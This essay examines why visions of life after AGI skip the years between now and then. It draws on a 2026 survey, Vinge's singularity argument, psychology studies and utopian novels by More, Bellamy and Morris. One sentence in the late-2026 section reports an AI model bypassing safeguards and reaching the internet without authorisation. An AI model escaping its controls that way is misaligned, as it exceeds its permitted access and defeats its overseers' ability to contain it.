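# Missing transition paths between the present and imagined worlds after AGI

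## What is left out when a future is described only at its end

Many writers have described the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), in company essays, philosophy, fiction and forum posts. Most show a settled society some decades from now, with most diseases cured, energy cheap and paid work optional. Few describe the *transition path*, an ordered account of the events, decisions and actors that lead from the present to that society. Some researchers now treat this omission as a problem in its own right, because the choices that are still open fall in the years left out.

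An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Here is life in 2045:

Marta lives in a mid-sized town in Ohio. She spends two mornings a week in a school garden, and a national dividend covers her rent and food. Last spring an AI physician found a tumour in her father's pancreas, and one course of injections cleared it. Electricity is so cheap that nobody reads the bill. The town assembly meets on Thursdays to discuss options laid out by an AI system. This month people are arguing about where to put a swimming lake.

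Here is Marta's story again, this time with dates. In 2028 the insurer where she handles claims dismisses two thirds of her department in one quarter. She is 34 and finds no comparable work. By 2030 so many of her neighbours have sold their homes that the county cannot fund its schools from property tax. A bill for a national dividend fails in the Senate in 2031 and passes in 2033, after a bank failure and an election fought almost entirely over the dividend. A levy on computing power pays for it, and two AI companies fight the levy in court until 2036. In 2034 a cyberattack shuts hospitals in five states for nine days. Washington and Beijing have each accused the other of hiding a training run (the months of computing that produce a new AI model), and four months after the attack they agree to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Marta's mother dies of cancer in 2037, when the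 injections that treat it have already been waiting three years for a trial. Regulators license them in 2039.

All of those dates are made up, and most would turn out wrong, but they let readers ask why the Senate changed its mind, whether the levy would raise enough, and what Marta lived on between 2028 and 2033. A description of 2045 alone leaves readers little to discuss except whether they would like to live there.

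### The terms

*AGI* is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all fields. The philosopher William MacAskill defines superintelligence similarly in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where he compares the coming change to the evolution of *Homo sapiens* rather than to the steam engine.

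Both words describe what machines can do, whereas "post-AGI" often describes the state of the world. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), uses it to mean a world in which advanced AI has already reshaped the economy and society at scale. In that sense, AGI could exist for years before the world became post-AGI, with hospitals, courts and payrolls running much as they do now.

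A vision's *end state* is the settled society it describes after the upheaval. The *intervening years* run from the present to the end state, including the time before and after AGI. A transition path is an account of those years in order, including who decided what. A chart of expected computing power shows dates but not decisions, so it is at most source material for a path.

Dated stories about AI come in two sorts that look alike on the page. A *scenario forecast* starts from the present and tells what its authors think could plausibly happen next. A *recommended path* tells what its authors think people should do. The difference comes out when somebody objects. "No government would agree to that" is a serious blow to a forecast. It does less damage to a recommendation, whose author may well concede that governments probably won't agree and still think that they should. (A recommendation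 that nobody could carry out is not much use either.)

### What the 2026 survey found

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* contains a more careful version of the complaint that "nobody says how we get there." It sorts proposals for a good future after AGI into five rough clusters. The table pairs each cluster with one of the assumptions the paper lists for it.

| Cluster | The future it describes | Something it assumes |
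|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Wealth is so great, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage before the means of coordination are in place |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone can leave | Leaving remains a real option even when some parties are vastly more capable than others |
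| Waypoint futures | Society keeps its options open and reflects before making permanent choices | The institutions that keep options open can last without creating new forms of lock-in |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a bounded share of the universe from its AI successors in return for survival | Humanity has some leverage, or the AI systems have their own reasons to offer a deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AI systems work out what people would want on reflection, and bring it about | The systems can extract those preferences without distorting them |

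Much of the missing history is in the right-hand column. For example, the assumption about strategic advantage requires that, in the intervening years, someone builds working tools for large-scale bargaining, and that until then every company and government that might have seized a commanding lead fails or declines to do so. Somebody would have to bring this about, but it appears in the vision only as a condition that already holds.

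The author finds that positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable arrangement but skip the period before it, when AI systems are gaining abilities, the means of coordination are incomplete and it is undecided who will hold power. That period may include a last scramble for position before abundance arrives. Choices made during it determine which future people get, so the author thinks the visions omit the part that readers could most easily act on.

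The survey also stresses that the clusters are ingredients that can be combined. A waypoint phase could come before any of the others, and a long period of reflection could end in a cosmic bargain. Combined this way, they begin to resemble a path from one society to the next. But the sequence starts at the waypoint, which leaves unexplained how a world of competing companies and states would get that far.

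The survey also distinguishes, across its clusters, between visions that name a destination and visions that name a process, which the author calls a "generator". A cosmic bargain names a destination. It specifies a settlement that fixes the structure of the future, and it succeeds only if people reach that settlement. Liberal pluralism names a process. It does not specify what people will do with their freedom, only that they will do it inside a framework that protects their right to leave. A process vision can succeed even if the resulting world looks unfamiliar, provided that people can still correct its course. The two kinds of vision differ most over *lock-in*, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. Someone who aims at a destination may be willing to close off options to secure it, while someone who favours a process would count that as failure.

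A process vision may describe how things happen without including a transition path from the present. I think the pluralist case is an example, and the survey's list of gaps also supports this.

Exit rights need courts, treaties or constitutions strong enough to bind parties of very unequal power, but the cluster doesn't specify what would play that role. It describes how people live once the framework exists, but not who first establishes it in the intervening years or whose resistance they must overcome.

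The survey's finding that these visions tend to lack a path is fairly good evidence about abstract proposals from one intellectual community, but weak evidence about everything else. It is one author's reading, presented as "personal takes", and the author did not count how many visions lack a path or publish a rule for deciding when one does. By the author's own account, the material comes almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruist, rationalist and analytic philosophy writing, the list is incomplete, and an AI model helped to edit and draft parts of the text. Fifteen named people commented on drafts, which helps, though several of them write in the same circles. The author also set out to describe high-level features such as values and incentives and mostly left aside concrete worldbuilding, where one would expect to find dated events, and this makes missing paths look more common.

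A little support comes from outside the survey, in the forum question *Are there any semi detailed future scenarios where we win*. The person who posted it had found detailed stories of the near future, including *AI 2027*, and wanted hopeful ones to set beside them. Descriptions of utopias were not enough, because they left open the question "how did we actually get there?" The poster reasoned that if ten optimistic scenarios shared some feature, that feature might be what really matters. That comparison is only possible if the scenarios include the steps that lead to the outcome.

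In Forethought's essay, MacAskill makes a related but different complaint, that almost no one has set out a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. The survey's five clusters suggest that such visions do exist, at least in outline. Both can be right, because MacAskill does not count a list of benefits, such as cured diseases, as a complete vision. But even a complete vision would not by itself describe the years between now and then.

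### Absent, asserted and implausible paths

Readers who complain that a vision "doesn't say how we get there" may have any of three different faults in mind.

Some proposals describe a future without giving any path to it. Stratified utopia, which the survey's author describes outside the five clusters, divides the cosmos into nested shells around Earth, with recognisably human life in the inner ones and stranger projects further out. The division could come about through markets, bargaining, preference extrapolation or an autocrat's mixed preferences. A world divided by markets would have a very different history from one divided by an autocrat, yet the proposal fits both. That need not count against it as a proposal about how to share resources, but it gives no guidance on what to do next.

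Other accounts assert the path in a sentence. *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder (2024), describes in some detail how people might spend their time once AI does most jobs. It gets there with the words "Now say we've had a leap in innovation and energy" and the supposition that the world has also moved beyond scarcity. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, then helps to meet basic needs, but the essay doesn't explain how it is enacted or funded. Laine and Hinder acknowledge that politics and conflict could prevent the happy outcome even with the technology in hand. They also mention, in one sentence, a possible period in which AI outthinks people but robots lag, making human manual work worth more than human intellectual work. That period could have been the start of a path, though leaving it undeveloped is reasonable in an essay about upsides.

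A path can also be complete but contain an implausible step. In Marta's story, Washington and Beijing agree to inspect each other's data centres within four months of a cyberattack. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept inspectors at each other's missile sites until a treaty of 1987, some four decades into the nuclear age. A step is implausible when the people involved lack the means or a reason to take it. Low probability alone does not make a step implausible, because any exact sequence of ten events is improbable.

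Treating an implausible step and a missing path as the same fault tends to count against the more detailed account. Readers can object to each step in a story with twenty dated steps, but a picture of the end state gives them no steps to dispute, so it can seem more sensible. Yet the detailed story may need only one repair, such as a longer negotiation or a worse crisis before it. If a sentence simply asserts a basic income, someone still has to work out who would vote for it, what taxes would fund it and who would oppose it. Until then, nobody can tell whether a believable path exists.

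### Why it is pressing in late 2026

MacAskill writes that the transition to superintelligence "is beginning now", and recent events at AI companies give some support to this. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also committed to waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable models. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence. A day earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that the new head of Google DeepMind credited recent gains in its Gemini models partly to AI's role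 in building AI, according to *AI巨头同日表态* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It is doubtful whether the restraint will spread. In September, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

The job figures are less dramatic and harder to interpret. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4% as 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefit were the lowest since 1969, though Thanksgiving lowered them slightly, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up 71% on October, with reorganisation around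 automation and AI among the reasons. The total for the year so far was still 41% below that of 2025.

An author writing now could begin a path with the developers' pauses. Mass job loss would still have to be a prediction, and the author would need to choose carefully how to measure it, since the unemployment rate can fall in a month when jobs disappear.

That author, or a critic of someone else's account, would naturally start by finding the gap, the point where the story skips ahead. The next step is to choose a target, because without one it is hard to say which events belong in the story. The author then builds the path from the present to the target and works out how it would harm the people who live through it, including Marta's mother. The finished path still has to be tested, preferably by people who would have to carry it out and might refuse.

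## Why the intervening years are hard to write

A writer who can imagine a town in 2045 can also imagine it in 2031, yet few describe the earlier year. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* speculates that most visions skip the transition because it is "super hard to reason about", but this explanation combines several different difficulties. Some would trouble any honest writer, while others are closer to reluctance, which a writer can overcome.

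### Too many branches

A writer who describes two events a year for 24 years ends up with 48 events. If each could either happen or not happen, there are 2^48 possible histories, about 281 trillion, and the writer has picked one.

The chosen history will probably not come true, even if every event in it is likely. When events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of getting all of them is the product of their separate chances:

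- At 95% each, 0.95^48 ≈ 0.085, or about 8.5%.
- At 90% each, 0.90^48 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

If the events in a timeline are independent, each needs a chance of about 98.6% for the whole timeline to have even odds, and few people could honestly claim that much confidence about an event in 2038. Even if the events are not independent, the timeline cannot be more probable than its least probable event.

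Events in a real history depend on one another. In Marta's story, the AI companies cannot fight the levy in court unless Congress passes it. Multiplying the percentages is still correct if "95%" means "95% likely, given that everything earlier in the story has happened", and the answer is still 8.5%. (This is the chain rule of probability, under which the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A.) If "95%" is instead the chance of each event on its own, multiplying can give a badly wrong answer.

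Suppose that all 48 events depend on whether Washington and Beijing get along, and that there is an 80% chance they do. Each event has a 99% chance if they get along and a 54% chance if they don't, so its overall chance is 90% (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54). The full timeline then has about a 49% chance (roughly 0.8 × 0.99^48), compared with 0.6% if the events were independent. The numbers are invented, but when events tend to happen together, the full story is always likelier than the product of their separate chances. Dependence can also make a story less likely. If mass layoffs in 2028 would push Congress to pass a dividend quickly, then a story with both the layoffs and a five-year wait for the dividend is less likely than the product of the two separate chances.

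The scenario *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difficulty. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research, so the effects compound and an error about speed would move every later date. The authors think progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

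The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't explain well why paths go missing, because an end state is also a conjunction. Marta's 2045 has a national dividend, a cheap cure for pancreatic cancer, almost free electricity and a working town assembly, and a world with all four is no more probable than a world with the least likely of them. Leaving out the path doesn't make 2045 any likelier, since the town still has to get there somehow. The probability of reaching an end state is the sum of the probabilities of all the distinct paths that lead to it. There may be millions of these, each very improbable, so showing that one path is improbable does little to show that the end state is.

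An improbable path can still be useful. A hospital that rehearses for a specific train crash does not expect that crash, but it may discover that half the phone numbers on its emergency list are wrong. Similarly, a story that gives dates for its events might reveal that nobody has the legal authority to inspect a data centre, which would cause trouble on many other paths. The survey's open questions include mapping the transition with a tree diagram. Nobody could draw a tree with 281 trillion tips, but many branches rejoin, and a writer mainly needs the forks where someone's decision changes what can happen later.

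### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued for a stricter limit. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones within thirty years. These minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still greater minds, in ever shorter steps. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can run "what if" experiments in their heads while other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Once greater minds arrived, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their best extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable.

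The intuition behind this is that a writer can't work out everything a far cleverer character would do without being that clever too. I find this convincing for particular moves but much less so for everything else. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next chess move, but can predict who will win and that each bishop will stay on squares of one colour. A superintelligence would presumably still need electricity and somewhere to put its computers, and a writer can reason about those needs.

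The argument does not cover the years before such minds arrive, and Vinge didn't treat it as if it did. He expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs, productive work to be left to a shrinking elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment to finally come true. He thought the arrival itself would probably surprise even the researchers involved. But when he asked what would happen a month or two afterwards, he said that he had nothing but analogies. He also believed that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. If people do have that freedom, the years before the arrival are the ones most worth writing about.

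How much of the transition a writer can foresee depends on its speed. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which takes hours or days, from a soft one, which takes years. After a hard takeoff, a writer would lose sight of events almost at once. In a soft takeoff, the loss would be gradual. AI systems would outdo people in one field after another while senators still voted and landlords still collected rent, and a writer could follow some of this but not all of it. Vinge called it "nearly impossible" to write a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding, but he still encouraged his audience to try to foresee what might happen. He advised them to distrust any single grand projection, work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. One of his own four scenarios had hardware progress levelling off, and another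 had computers disappearing altogether.

Vinge's argument is an odd defence for a vision that describes 2045 and skips 2031. If superintelligence arrives between those years, the settled society comes after the point where Vinge says prediction fails, but much of the path comes before it. An author can fairly reply that the picture of 2045 is a wish and not a prediction, but they could also recommend a path to the society they wish for.

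### Soon checked, and soon resented

A claim about 2028 can turn out wrong by 2029. Vinge knowingly took this risk. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promises for thirty years, so Vinge dated his own claim, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If a writer describes only 2045, readers have nothing to check for almost two decades.

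Near-term stories also need losers and culprits. If an insurer dismisses two thirds of a department in 2028, readers will want to know which insurer, and the insurer may ask why it was chosen. *AI 2027* invents a company called OpenBrain "to avoid singling out any one existing company", although it has the real Chinese government steal the company's model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had planned in 2021 to forecast all the way to AGI but, as he put it in the introduction that Manuel copied, "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. Contest rules can also discourage bad news, as when a 2022 worldbuilding contest excluded catastrophe. By contrast, a story set in 2045, when a dividend already covers Marta's rent, doesn't have to name anyone who opposed the dividend.

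This explanation is plausible, but only a handful of anecdotes support it. "Chickened out" leaves unclear what Kokotajlo feared, which could have been embarrassment or the difficulty of the work. Being checked can also benefit a forecaster. His biography on the *AI 2027* page highlights how well his earlier predictions have held up, and a forecaster with that record has good reason to make more checkable claims. I expect accountability to silence mainly people whose standing doesn't depend on forecasting, such as executives and officials, but a fair test would have to compare what they publish with what they write in private.

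### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Psychology offers another possible reason. According to *construal level theory*, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. Someone who imagines locking a door next year will supposedly think of keeping the house safe, while someone who imagines locking it tonight will think of turning a key. Under the theory, people making decisions about the distant future also give more weight to whether an outcome is desirable and less to whether it is feasible. This may be why a person can explain what would make 2045 pleasant but not what the Senate would do to get there.

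The fit is not perfect, because 2031 is closer than 2045 and should be easier for writers to picture in concrete terms, yet utopias are often full of concrete things like swimming lakes.

More seriously, the effect may hardly exist. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues led an international test of the theory, reported in 2026 in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. According to a social media post by nicebread (2026), the sample was 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. To test distance in time, the teams repeated a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope. The average answers of the two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations in the original study and by 0.08 in the new one (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16).

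To see how small that is, pick one person at random from each group. With the original effect, the person thinking about the distant future would give the more abstract answers about 74% of the time. With the new one, the figure is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. (Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

Distance in space and low likelihood had effects of 0.04 and 0.03, and both intervals included zero. Social distance had an effect of −0.27, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That reversal disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in how positive the abstract and concrete answers sounded.

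Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, had already noted signs of publication bias and a median sample of only 48 people in earlier studies. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) concluded from the published statistics that there was no credible evidence for the effects, but allowed that a large enough sample might still produce a statistically significant result. This is roughly what happened when the new test measured the effect of distance in time. Critics of that test object that many participants were inattentive and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and they report a new study in which distance in time does have an effect. They may be right that some effect exists, but one anywhere near 0.08 is too small to explain why so many writers leave out the same years.

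### Detail can make a story too convincing

The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

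They also tested forecasters, at a congress in Istanbul in 1982. The 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, over three times as high, though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which seems to have made the whole story easier to believe.

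How many people make the error depends on the wording. In another problem in the same paper, the share who made it fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, instead of what percentage did.

None of this explains why writers leave the path out. If anything, an author who wanted readers to believe in an imagined 2045 should give them a vivid chain of causes leading up to it. But detail also gives readers more steps to dispute, so its effect probably depends on how people read. The fallacy does give careful writers a reason to be nervous about their own detail. One remedy is to state a probability for the whole story next to the probabilities of its parts.

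### Imagining the work and imagining the reward

The psychologist Shelley Taylor became interested in this subject because she was annoyed by self-help books that told readers to picture themselves rich, popular and relaxed. *Envisioning the Future and Self-Regulation* (Taylor, 2014) describes a 1999 experiment in which Pham and Taylor compared that advice with imagining the work. About a week before their first midterm exam, some psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, began spending several minutes a day picturing themselves at a desk or on a bed, studying chapters and lecture notes. Others pictured themselves beaming as they found the grade they wanted in the glass case where grades would be posted. A control group only tracked its studying.

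The students who imagined studying started earlier, studied for longer and scored several points higher. Better planning and lower anxiety seemed to explain the gain. The students who imagined the grade reported more motivation than anyone else but hardly studied more. In a second study, students who imagined the grade did worse than the control group, and by the night before the exam they had lowered the grade they hoped for by a full letter.

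Taylor's account gives no sample sizes for these studies and describes the effect only as "several points". Her team's earlier study of coursework also had less clear-cut results. In it, students chose a project due within the week, and the researchers recorded which students kept to their own schedules.

| What students did each day | Started when they said they would | Finished when they said they would |
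|---|---|---|
| Monitored their progress only | 14% | 14% |
| Imagined doing the work | 24% | 41% |
| Imagined the finished project | 26% | 33% |

Imagining the reward helped here too, though nobody checked whether the projects were any good.

Later research does not settle whether imagining steps generally works better than imagining outcomes. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change* (Cole, Smith and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 comparisons with 5,685 participants, mostly from studies of students. Overall, imagining a future action or result improved behaviour by about half a standard deviation. Imagining the steps alone had an average effect of 0.17 across only five comparisons, with an interval that included zero. Imagining a desired outcome had an effect of 0.23 across fifteen comparisons. The differences between the types of imagining were not statistically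 significant.

Evidence conflicts on whether imagining the steps and the outcome together gives the benefits of both. In Pham and Taylor's second study, students who imagined both the studying and the grade practised less faithfully, and their marks were closer to those of students who imagined only the grade. Yet in the analysis by Cole and colleagues, desired outcomes combined with steps or obstacles had an effect of 0.61, from eight comparisons. In *On the Dangers of Overthinking*, Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski (2025) asked 73 Polish students to write about an upcoming exam, and compared those who mentioned a good result and then the obstacles with those who mentioned only the good result. The researchers expected daydreaming about the exam to help the first group, but students in that group who did it often got especially low grades. The study was small and did not assign anyone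 to a way of thinking, so it is weak evidence about causes.

Taylor had worried that imagining the work would be a bit depressing, because it is much more fun to think about how great a project will be when it's done. Her remark may be the most useful detail for explaining why paths go missing, since the same might well be true of writing about 2045. But her experiments measured how imagining affected students, not why people choose to imagine one thing over another.

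We can learn little about institutions from studies of students who picture themselves studying. A student can do what she pictures, but someone who pictures the Senate passing a dividend in 2033 has no vote there, and the companies that would pay for it will have other plans. Students also know roughly what studying involves, don't need anyone else to agree on the goal, and get their grade within days. A government planning for AGI has none of these advantages. To learn whether a written path helps a government prepare, researchers would have to give some ministries a path with dates and others only a description of the end state, then compare what each ministry did in the following years.

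## How to recognise a story that skips its own history

Novelists skipped the intervening years long before anyone wrote about AGI. Most of them used a *time-skip device*, a way of putting readers in the end state without taking them through the years before it. The common devices are easy to spot, but it takes more care to see whether the writer has also supplied the missing history, usually in a conversation between a newcomer and a well-informed local.

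### A king, a dreamer, a reporter and a comet

In *Utopia* (1516), More has a traveller called Raphael Hythloday describe an island where nobody owns property and people work six hours a day. Its history began when King Utopus conquered a stretch of the mainland, brought its "rude" inhabitants under good government, and made them and his own soldiers dig a fifteen-mile channel to turn it into an island. More covers this history in a few sentences. A verse in the first edition, spoken by the island, is even briefer, saying that Utopus "made me an isle that once no island was".

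In Thomas More's *Utopia*, the Utopians keep careful records that go back 1,760 years, and Hythloday spent five years in their capital. He reports from the records that houses once had mud walls and thatched roofs and now have three storeys and flat roofs, but he doesn't say how Utopus got landowners to give up their land, or whether their grandchildren tried to get it back.

In Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *L'An 2440* (1771), a Parisian falls asleep and wakes up in a clean, well-governed Paris almost seven centuries later. A local tells him that the revolution took no effort, because a philosopher king voluntarily gave up most of his power. Mercier seems to have doubted this, since he says in a footnote that some states can only reach freedom through a civil war. He later claimed to have prophesied the French Revolution, although in his novel a prince pulls down the Bastille, and in 1789 a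 crowd stormed it.

Ernest Callenbach used a journalist instead of a sleeper. In *Ecotopia* (1975), William Weston is the first American reporter to officially visit the country formed when northern California, Oregon and Washington seceded almost twenty years earlier. The border has been closed ever since, which explains why Weston knows little and asks many questions. His hosts tell him about some of the bad years, including their threat to set off nuclear mines they said they had hidden in American cities. Like King Utopus's channel, the threat keeps outsiders away while the secessionists build something new.

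In the first part of H. G. Wells's *In the Days of the Comet* (1906), a poor young clerk hunts his former sweetheart and her rich lover with a revolver, while Britain and Germany go to war. Then green vapour from a comet puts everyone to sleep for a few hours, and they wake up reasonable. The politicians cannot think why they were fighting, so they stop. Wells describes the misery beforehand and some of the rebuilding afterwards, so he skips very little time, but by changing the people he removes the reason those years would have been hard. Nobody has to win over the mine owners, because the vapour has made them reasonable too. A writer who has AI advisers make every voter and chief executive wise, just before they have to share power, removes the same difficulty.

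### How Dr Leete explains the change

The best-known sleeper is Julian West, in Bellamy's *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887* (1888). West, a rich Bostonian, falls asleep on 30 May 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation owns all industry and employs everyone. He asks his host, Dr Leete, how society solved the labour question. Leete replies that it "may be said to have solved itself", through a process of industrial evolution "which could not have terminated otherwise". He says people only had to recognise the process and cooperate with it.

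According to Leete, the change began when small firms merged into large ones. A worker who had mattered to a small employer meant nothing to a large corporation, so workers formed unions and went on strike. The public hated the corporations, but the mergers continued until a few syndicates controlled every railway and every important kind of manufacturing. People then realised that the syndicates were extremely efficient. Early in the twentieth century, one final merger put all the country's capital into a single company that belonged to everybody, which Leete calls the Great Trust. West assumes this took "great bloodshed", but Leete says there was "absolutely no violence" because the whole population wanted it.

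This is more than Hythloday offers, and the first half is a reasonable description of American business in the 1880s. The second half depends on several assumptions.

The mergers have to continue until only one firm is left. Leete thinks this was inevitable because furious public opposition had failed to stop them, and he takes this failure as proof that they had a strong economic cause. But opposition can also fail because the owners have politicians or soldiers on their side. Congress passed an antitrust law in 1890, and in 1911, around the time the Great Trust was due, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil. Bellamy would not have welcomed the break-up. Many critics of his day saw the trusts as the main enemy, but, as an essay on the history site Bunk points out, he had no sentimental attachment to small-scale capitalism. He wanted the future he thought inevitable, which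 is a good reason to check his argument carefully.

Leete also treats it as an axiom that bigger businesses can run on simpler principles. If so, a firm that runs the whole economy should be the simplest to run. He offers no evidence beyond the success of the syndicates, each of which still had outside customers, suppliers and prices to guide its decisions.

The largest gap concerns the owners. People who held every railway in the country would surely object to losing them, or at least name a price, but Leete mentions no law, vote or payment. He says that industry and commerce "were intrusted to a single syndicate representing the people", without saying by whom. A few lines later he attributes the decision to "the people of the United States", a group that would have to include the railway owners. Sentences like these, which describe great changes without saying who in particular made them,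 are a sign that a story has skipped its own history.

West protests that no one in 1887 saw any such evolution under way. Leete blames their "singular blindness". He can be this confident because he lives in 2000, when the Great Trust already exists. Its existence doesn't show that it was inevitable, but a conversation set in the end state makes it easy to confuse the two.

### What Bellamy added nine years later

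Bellamy returned to the same characters in *Equality* (1897). He wrote in the preface that what he had left out of the first book had "loomed up as so much more important than what it contained". The transition was not the only omission he had in mind, but several chapters deal with it.

In these chapters Leete describes a generation of defeats. Workers go through ten or fifteen thousand strikes and lockouts in 25 years and end up worse off. Farmers campaign for a larger money supply, which would not have saved them. The militia practises street firing, and in 1892 five states have troops out against strikers at the same time. Employers win election after election because workers are afraid of losing their jobs if they vote against them. This undermines the argument in the first book, because if troops and threats to workers' jobs helped to defeat the opposition, its defeat is poor evidence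 that the trusts were economically necessary.

Public feeling changes when people come to see economic equality as a Christian duty. This "Great Revival" also wins over most of the capitalists. Leete says it worked "not so much by breaking down opposition as by melting it away", which makes it rather like Wells's comet.

But Bellamy also supplies a practical plan, which is far better than anything in the earlier book. Leete calls it a flanking manoeuvre, because the government never attacks private business directly:

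1. Voters agree to public ownership of railways, telegraphs, coal mines and other businesses that are already close to monopolies. Together with existing federal employees, this makes about 5 million people who depend on public wages, counting families. (That was roughly one American in thirteen at the 1890 census.)
2. States that the revolutionary party already governs offer food and lodging to anyone who will work for them, which frees workers to vote as they like.
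3. The party wins national power and opens stores that sell to public employees at cost. Customers pay in scrip, which employees get by exchanging their wages at face value.
4. The government starts farms and factories to supply the stores. It takes over idle plants and pays their owners a very low rate of interest.
5. Once the system works, anyone who applies gets a public job. Private employers then can't find staff, their money buys less and less, and eventually they apply too.

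The second step has to come before the third, because frightened workers would not have voted for the party. *Looking Backward* has no such ordering, and its mergers simply continue until they are complete.

Readers can also check the numbers. Leete says scrip traded at a premium of 300 to 500% over ordinary money, so a dollar of scrip cost between four and six ordinary dollars. But he also says employees at first paid perhaps half to two thirds of private prices, which would make a dollar of scrip worth only $1.50 to $2. The remaining premium would have to come from better quality, from savings once the government made its own goods, and from a widespread belief that ordinary money would soon be worthless. This could happen, but it means the plan relies on a collapse of the currency, which would wipe out a widow's savings along with a millionaire's some time before the government guarantees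 everyone a living.

Leete also retreats on violence. He still says there was no war, but he now says that many smaller clashes added up to "a considerable amount of violence and bloodshed".

### Morris tells the history as a war

The designer and socialist William Morris disliked *Looking Backward*. In an 1889 review for *Commonweal*, the newspaper of the Socialist League, he objected to its idea that the great monopolies would become socialism without serious disturbance. In 1890 he serialised his own utopia, *News from Nowhere*, in the same newspaper. It uses the same device as Bellamy's book: a man goes to bed in London, wakes up in a future without money, and questions an old man called Hammond. When the visitor asks whether the change came peacefully, Hammond answers that "it was war from beginning to end". The device alone therefore doesn't make a story skip its history.

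In the chapter *How the Change Came*, Hammond begins with reforms that only partly work. Workers win a shorter day, then need a minimum wage to stop employers from cutting their pay. Parliament next caps the prices of necessities so that workers can afford them on the new wages. Business owners protest that commerce is collapsing, and the government responds by opening its own factories, which are corrupt and inefficient. These factories nearly fail in the slump of 1952, and a large part of the population lives on charity. A federation of almost all the unions then demands control of the country's natural resources and machinery.

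Police break up a meeting in Trafalgar Square and five people die. After a second, larger meeting the government declares a state of siege, and at the next meeting soldiers surround the crowd and open fire. They kill between one and two thousand people in about a minute, and then refuse to fire again. A jury acquits the workers' leaders. When a new government arrests them again, a general strike stops the railways, telegraphs and most newspapers, and by the third day a magistrate has to release them. The government recognises their committee, but armed bands of upper-class young men begin a civil war, and eventually the government joins them. The government and the bands lose mainly because nobody will work for them outside the places they control by force.

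Hammond's story has faults, but almost every event in it leaves somebody with a decision to make, and some people decide badly. Union officials steal strike funds, and the workers' committee arms its followers without training them. Morris could also draw on his experience in the demonstration that police broke up around Trafalgar Square on 13 November 1887.

Morris also had a practical reason to write the chapter. According to The Victorian Web, British socialists in 1890 were fighting over how to bring about the new society. Some in the Socialist League wanted violent action, others wanted to stand for election, and Morris stood between them. He contributed a story in which parliamentary reforms stall and riots achieve little without organisation. Members who read it could disagree with particular steps and act on their disagreement at the next meeting.

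The story is weakest early on, where Hammond says that the reforms might have raised some workers to near middle-class comfort and left a class of "most miserable slaves" beneath them, worse off than before. He dismisses this serious alternative by saying that workers had an instinct for freedom. Morris also writes much less about how people fed and housed themselves after the war than about the fighting.

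### Two later attempts

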